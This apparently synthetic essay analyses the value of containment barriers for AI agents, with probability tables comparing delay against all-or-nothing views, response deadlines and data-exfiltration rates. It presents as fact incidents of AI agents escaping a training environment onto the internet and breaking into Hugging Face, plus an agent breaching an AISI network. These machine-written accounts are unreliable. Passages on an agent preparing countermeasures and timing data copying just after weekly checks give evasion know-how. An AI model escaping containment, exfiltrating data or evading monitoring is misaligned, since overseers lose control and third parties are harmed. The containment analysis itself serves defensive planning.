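Suppose an agent's attack takes 60 minutes and passes alarms at the start, after 20 minutes and after 50 minutes. Each alarm independently has a 50% chance of detecting the agent, and the defenders need 30 minutes to respond. Only the last alarm comes too late, so the chance of interrupting the attack is 75%. Adding 15 minutes of work after the last alarm doesn't change that chance, because the defenders would have only 25 minutes to respond. Adding 25 minutes there gives them enough time and raises the chance to 87.5%. Adding the 25 minutes before the first alarm instead would leave the chance at 75%.

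Detection is often the slowest part. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined a public database of security breaches up to 2016. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach, and never less than 10 hours. Only four also had an exact figure for how long the attackers took to remove data.

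| Time to remove data | Time to discovery |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 year |

In all four incidents, the attackers finished before the attack was discovered. The first is the only one in which doubling their work would clearly have led to discovery before they finished. Four incidents are too few to generalise from, but they show that a real delay can be too short to matter.

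In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI responded faster than the average victim in that database. In one, an OpenAI agent that had reached the internet from a training environment ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). In the other, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the response was much slower. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. A barrier would have had to hold for about eight days for OpenAI to have stopped that attack.

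The calculations below take the deadline as given and measure it from the agent's first attempt. They assume that the defenders always stop an agent that is still inside at the deadline.

### What added strength gains on each view

On the proportional view, a stronger barrier always adds some delay, but the delay may be too short to be useful. Suppose breach times follow an exponential distribution and the defenders need 48 hours. If a barrier would hold a human team for 24 hours on average, it would hold an agent that works a thousand times as fast for an average of 86 seconds.

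| Times the owner doubles the barrier's strength | Average breach time | Chance of holding for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 seconds | Practically 0% |
| 8 | 6 hours | 0.04% |
| 9 | 12 hours | 2% |
| 10 | 25 hours | 14% |
| 11 | 49 hours | 38% |
| 12 | 4 days | 61% |
| 13 | 8 days | 78% |

The first eight doublings achieve almost nothing, while the eleventh and twelfth each add more than 20 percentage points. So even someone who fully accepts the proportional view should expect small improvements to a weak barrier to be nearly useless if the response is slow. Twelve doublings are easy for an encryption key, which needs only 12 more bits, but it may be impossible to make a team of human approvers or a piece of isolation software 4,000 times as hard to get past.

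On the all-or-nothing view, the barrier's value is B times the chance that it holds, so strengthening it adds value only by raising that chance. Extra work that leaves a usable flaw in place adds nothing, while replacing the flawed component may add a great deal, even if the replacement appears to take no more work to attack. The deadline hardly matters, because a barrier that holds for a day also holds for a month.

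### Choosing between two improvements

Suppose the laboratory can make only one change to its isolated machine, and the response deadline is 48 hours. Option A doubles the work needed to escape by any known route. Option B replaces a complicated component with a simpler one that someone has proved correct, which adds ten percentage points to the chance that the agent cannot escape at all.

If the proportional view is right, breach time is now exponentially distributed with an average of 24 hours, and the machine has no chance of holding forever. Its chance of lasting 48 hours is exp(−48/24), or 0.14. Option A doubles the average to 48 hours, which raises the chance to exp(−48/48), or 0.37, a gain of 0.23. Option B gains only 0.10 × (1 − 0.14), or about 0.09, because some of the machines it makes unbreachable would have lasted 48 hours anyway.

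If the all-or-nothing view is right, option A gains nothing and option B gains the full 0.10.

Let c be the owner's credence in the proportional view, meaning the probability she gives to its being right. Option A is better if

0.23c > 0.09c + 0.10(1 − c),

which, with unrounded figures, is true when c is above about 0.41. An owner who considers the two views equally likely should choose A, though not by much, since its expected gain is 0.12 against 0.09 for B. Someone who thinks real barriers follow the mixture model, with some falling at once, some after a while and some never, can use roughly the same calculation by reading c as the share that fall after a while.

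The choice is just as sensitive to how much B adds. If it adds five percentage points instead of ten, A is better whenever c is above 0.21. If it adds 20, A is better only when c is above 0.77. An owner could therefore think carefully about which view is right and still choose badly because she misjudged the new component.

Changing the deadline affects A much more than B:

| Response deadline | A's gain, proportional view | B's gain, proportional view | A is better if c is above |
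|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 8 hours | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 24 hours | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 48 hours | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 96 hours | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 8 days | 0.02 | 0.10 | Never |

On the all-or-nothing view, A still adds nothing and B adds 0.10 at every deadline in the table, as long as "at once" means before the shortest one. On the proportional view, A adds little when the deadline is very short, because the machine would probably have held that long without it. A also adds little when the deadline is very long, because even the improved machine will probably have been breached by then. Beyond about 105 hours, B is better even on the proportional view. With a response as slow as OpenAI's in July 2026, this owner should choose B whichever view she holds.

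On the proportional view, a faster response can replace a stronger barrier. The chance of holding depends only on the deadline divided by the average breach time, so cutting the deadline from 48 to 24 hours raises that chance by 0.23, as much as option A does. On the all-or-nothing view, a faster response gains nothing unless it becomes faster than the breach.

Without a deadline, the answer depends on how long the barrier will be needed. If every hour of containment over 30 days counts equally, option A adds 24 hours on average under the proportional view and none under the all-or-nothing view. Option B adds about 70 hours under the proportional view and 72 under the all-or-nothing view, because each machine that is never breached stays contained for the whole month. B is therefore better under both views over 30 days, but A is better under the proportional view for periods shorter than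 about 11 days.

### Sharp thresholds and an unknown agent

Suppose the all-or-nothing view is exactly right, so the isolated machine has a sharp capability threshold. Strengthening the machine raises the threshold, but the owner doesn't know how capable her agent is. Her best guess is 1,000 on some scale, and she thinks there is a 68% chance that the true figure is between 100 and 10,000. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she should value different thresholds like this:

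| Machine's threshold | Chance that it holds | Gain from doubling the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 100 | 16% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 84% | 6 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 1 |

No machine in the table delays any agent by a minute, yet the expected value rises smoothly with strength. If she learned that the agent's capability was exactly 3,000, the value would instead jump at that point. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 2,000 would gain nothing, and raising it from 2,000 to 4,000 would make the machine completely secure. Until she knows the agent's capability, she has good reason to pay for partial improvements, especially when the threshold is close to her best guess of that capability.

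Security planners distinguish this kind of uncertainty from chance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations* (2008) treats detection and delay as random, but the attacker's equipment, training and knowledge as facts the defender doesn't know. Most earlier evaluations had assumed a very well-resourced attacker. Sandia National Laboratories' *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013) criticises the similar practice of using worst-case delay times, which are often unrealistic and make protection very expensive.

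If the owner assumes the worst case, the strongest agent anyone can imagine, every all-or-nothing barrier with a finite threshold is worth nothing, and she has no reason to prefer one to another. Expecting a superhuman agent to be close to that worst case is a reason to raise her best guess of its strength, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If she raises her best guess to 100,000 and remains equally unsure, a barrier with a threshold of 10,000 still has a 16% chance of holding.

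However, breaches are more likely to happen together when the uncertainty is about the agent's capability than when it comes from independent chance. Suppose 100 laboratories run the same agent on identical machines, each with an 84% chance of holding. If chance decides each case independently, about 16 machines fail. If the only uncertainty is the agent's capability, either all 100 hold or all 100 fail, with a 16% chance that all fail. The expected number of breaches is the same, but 100 simultaneous breaches may be far more than 100 times as bad as one.

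A higher threshold can also gain time because developers need longer to build an agent that can cross it. If time horizon is the right measure of capability and keeps doubling every 4.7 months, each doubling of the threshold keeps the machine secure for another 4.7 months. This delay exists even on the all-or-nothing view, although no individual agent spends those months trying to get out. If safety research reduces risk by one percentage point a year, 4.7 months of it would reduce risk by about 0.4 points, over a hundred times as much as the 24 hours from option A. The comparison assumes that researchers use the extra months and that the agent has no other way to do harm.

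### Where the views agree

Both views imply that delay is worthless if nobody responds and the harm is merely postponed. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which didn't operate before 8:00 on weekdays. The defenders had plenty of time but no one to send, so even doubling the length of the flight would have been worthless unless it lasted until 8:00.

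The agent can also use the time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that containment may delay a permanent loss of control without ending the agent's efforts to gain power, and that such an agent would prepare countermeasures. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as its defenders, one hour of delay gives it the equivalent of about six weeks of human thought. Defenders who spend the delay working out what to do could therefore end up worse off than before. But if they already know what to do, such as cutting the power, and the agent can't act on its plans from inside containment, they don't have to outthink it. The paper recommends preparing responses in advance and matching them to the severity of the incident. For the least severe incidents, these include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.

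Supporters of both views should also value a fixed execution time if staff can respond within it. Once an agent has found a way out, copying 100 gigabytes over a line limited to one megabyte a second takes about 28 hours. If an alarm goes off when the copying starts and staff need 2.5 hours to disconnect the line, they will cut it off more than a day before the copying would finish. Supporters of the all-or-nothing view can accept this because their claim is about finding the way out, not about how fast data moves.

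With a slow response, the same limit loses most of its value. If staff check the line once a week and the copying starts at a random moment, they catch it about one time in six. An agent that knows the schedule can start just after a check and finish before the next one. A weekly check would still catch the transfer of a terabyte, whenever it started, because that takes 11.6 days.

### Weaker agents and warnings

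The discussion so far has assumed that the barrier has to stop only one agent. Laboratories run many, and a barrier that is useless against the most capable agent may stop the others completely. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its attempts. A laboratory using both would have good reason to keep such a barrier even after Astra had broken it, because it could still stop Sol.

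If weaker agents couldn't cause a catastrophe, that is a reason to give their breaches a smaller B, but there may also be many more of these agents. Ten attempts a year by weaker agents, each of which could do $1 million of damage, matter as much as a 1% yearly chance that a superhuman agent does $1 billion of damage. If a superhuman agent could cause human extinction, no plausible number of small breaches would matter as much, and stopping weaker agents is valuable mainly for what people learn from their attempts.

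A barrier's location affects which agents it stops. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post that criticises Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis, distinguishes containing an AI where it runs from stopping it where it tries to do harm. A careless or malicious user can remove the restrictions from a model that anyone can download. To attack a protected power station, that model would still have to get past the barriers around it, as would a model controlled by a hostile government. But there are many more possible targets than AI laboratories, and the post expresses doubt that people will protect enough of them.

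A barrier can also reveal what an agent is willing to do. An agent with unrestricted access never has to break a rule to get what it wants, so its owner may not learn that it would break one. OpenAI called the July 2026 incident a "warning shot". TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* argues that the incident helped because the organisations found weaknesses before criminals could use the same techniques widely. The article is by a manager at a security company, who has a commercial interest in the lesson, but the point is reasonable.

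Such a warning comes with the least harm when the attempt fails, which is also possible under the all-or-nothing view. If an agent breaks an outer barrier at once but a second barrier holds, an alarm between the two alerts the owner before any harm occurs. The outer barrier is then valuable for detecting the attempt, even though it doesn't delay the agent.

A patient agent gives no warning while it waits, though the barrier still keeps it inside. The IAEA similarly cautions that the absence of attacks on nuclear sites doesn't prove that the defences have deterred anyone.

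### Lost work and false confidence

Containment can also disrupt legitimate work. The IAEA says that managers should ensure protection doesn't unduly affect a site's operations, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that leave systems usable. A laboratory can account for this by subtracting the value of the lost work from V. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year that the agent will try to get out, and stopping it would be worth $1 billion. With the 48-hour deadline, option A is worth $11.6 million if the proportional view is right and nothing if it is wrong. If A also slows use of the agent, costing $8 million in lost work, it is worthwhile only if the owner's credence in the proportional view is above 69%. At a credence of 50%, A would lose money on average. B would too at the same cost, since its expected gain is $4.7 million.

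The owner needs an estimate of how much each restriction raises S(r), even if $1 billion is far too low a loss for a superhuman agent, as supporters of containment may argue. If the loss is 100 times as large, the lost work hardly matters and either option is easily worth it, but the same argument would justify almost any restriction, including ones that do nothing. She also has to consider that staff may create an unofficial way round a barrier they find too inconvenient.

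The most worrying drawback may be false confidence. An owner who believes her agent is contained may give it riskier work or run it more often. On the proportional view, option A lowers the chance of a breach within 48 hours from 86% to 63%. If she then faces 37% more attempts, she can expect as many breaches as before. On the all-or-nothing view, any increase in attempts after choosing A makes her worse off, because the chance of a breach hasn't changed.

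This objection is strongest against barriers whose benefit nobody has estimated. An owner who knows that the improved machine still has a 63% chance of being breached within 48 hours is unlikely to treat it as secure. If she knows only that it has "twice the protection", she could easily take on more than 37% extra risk.
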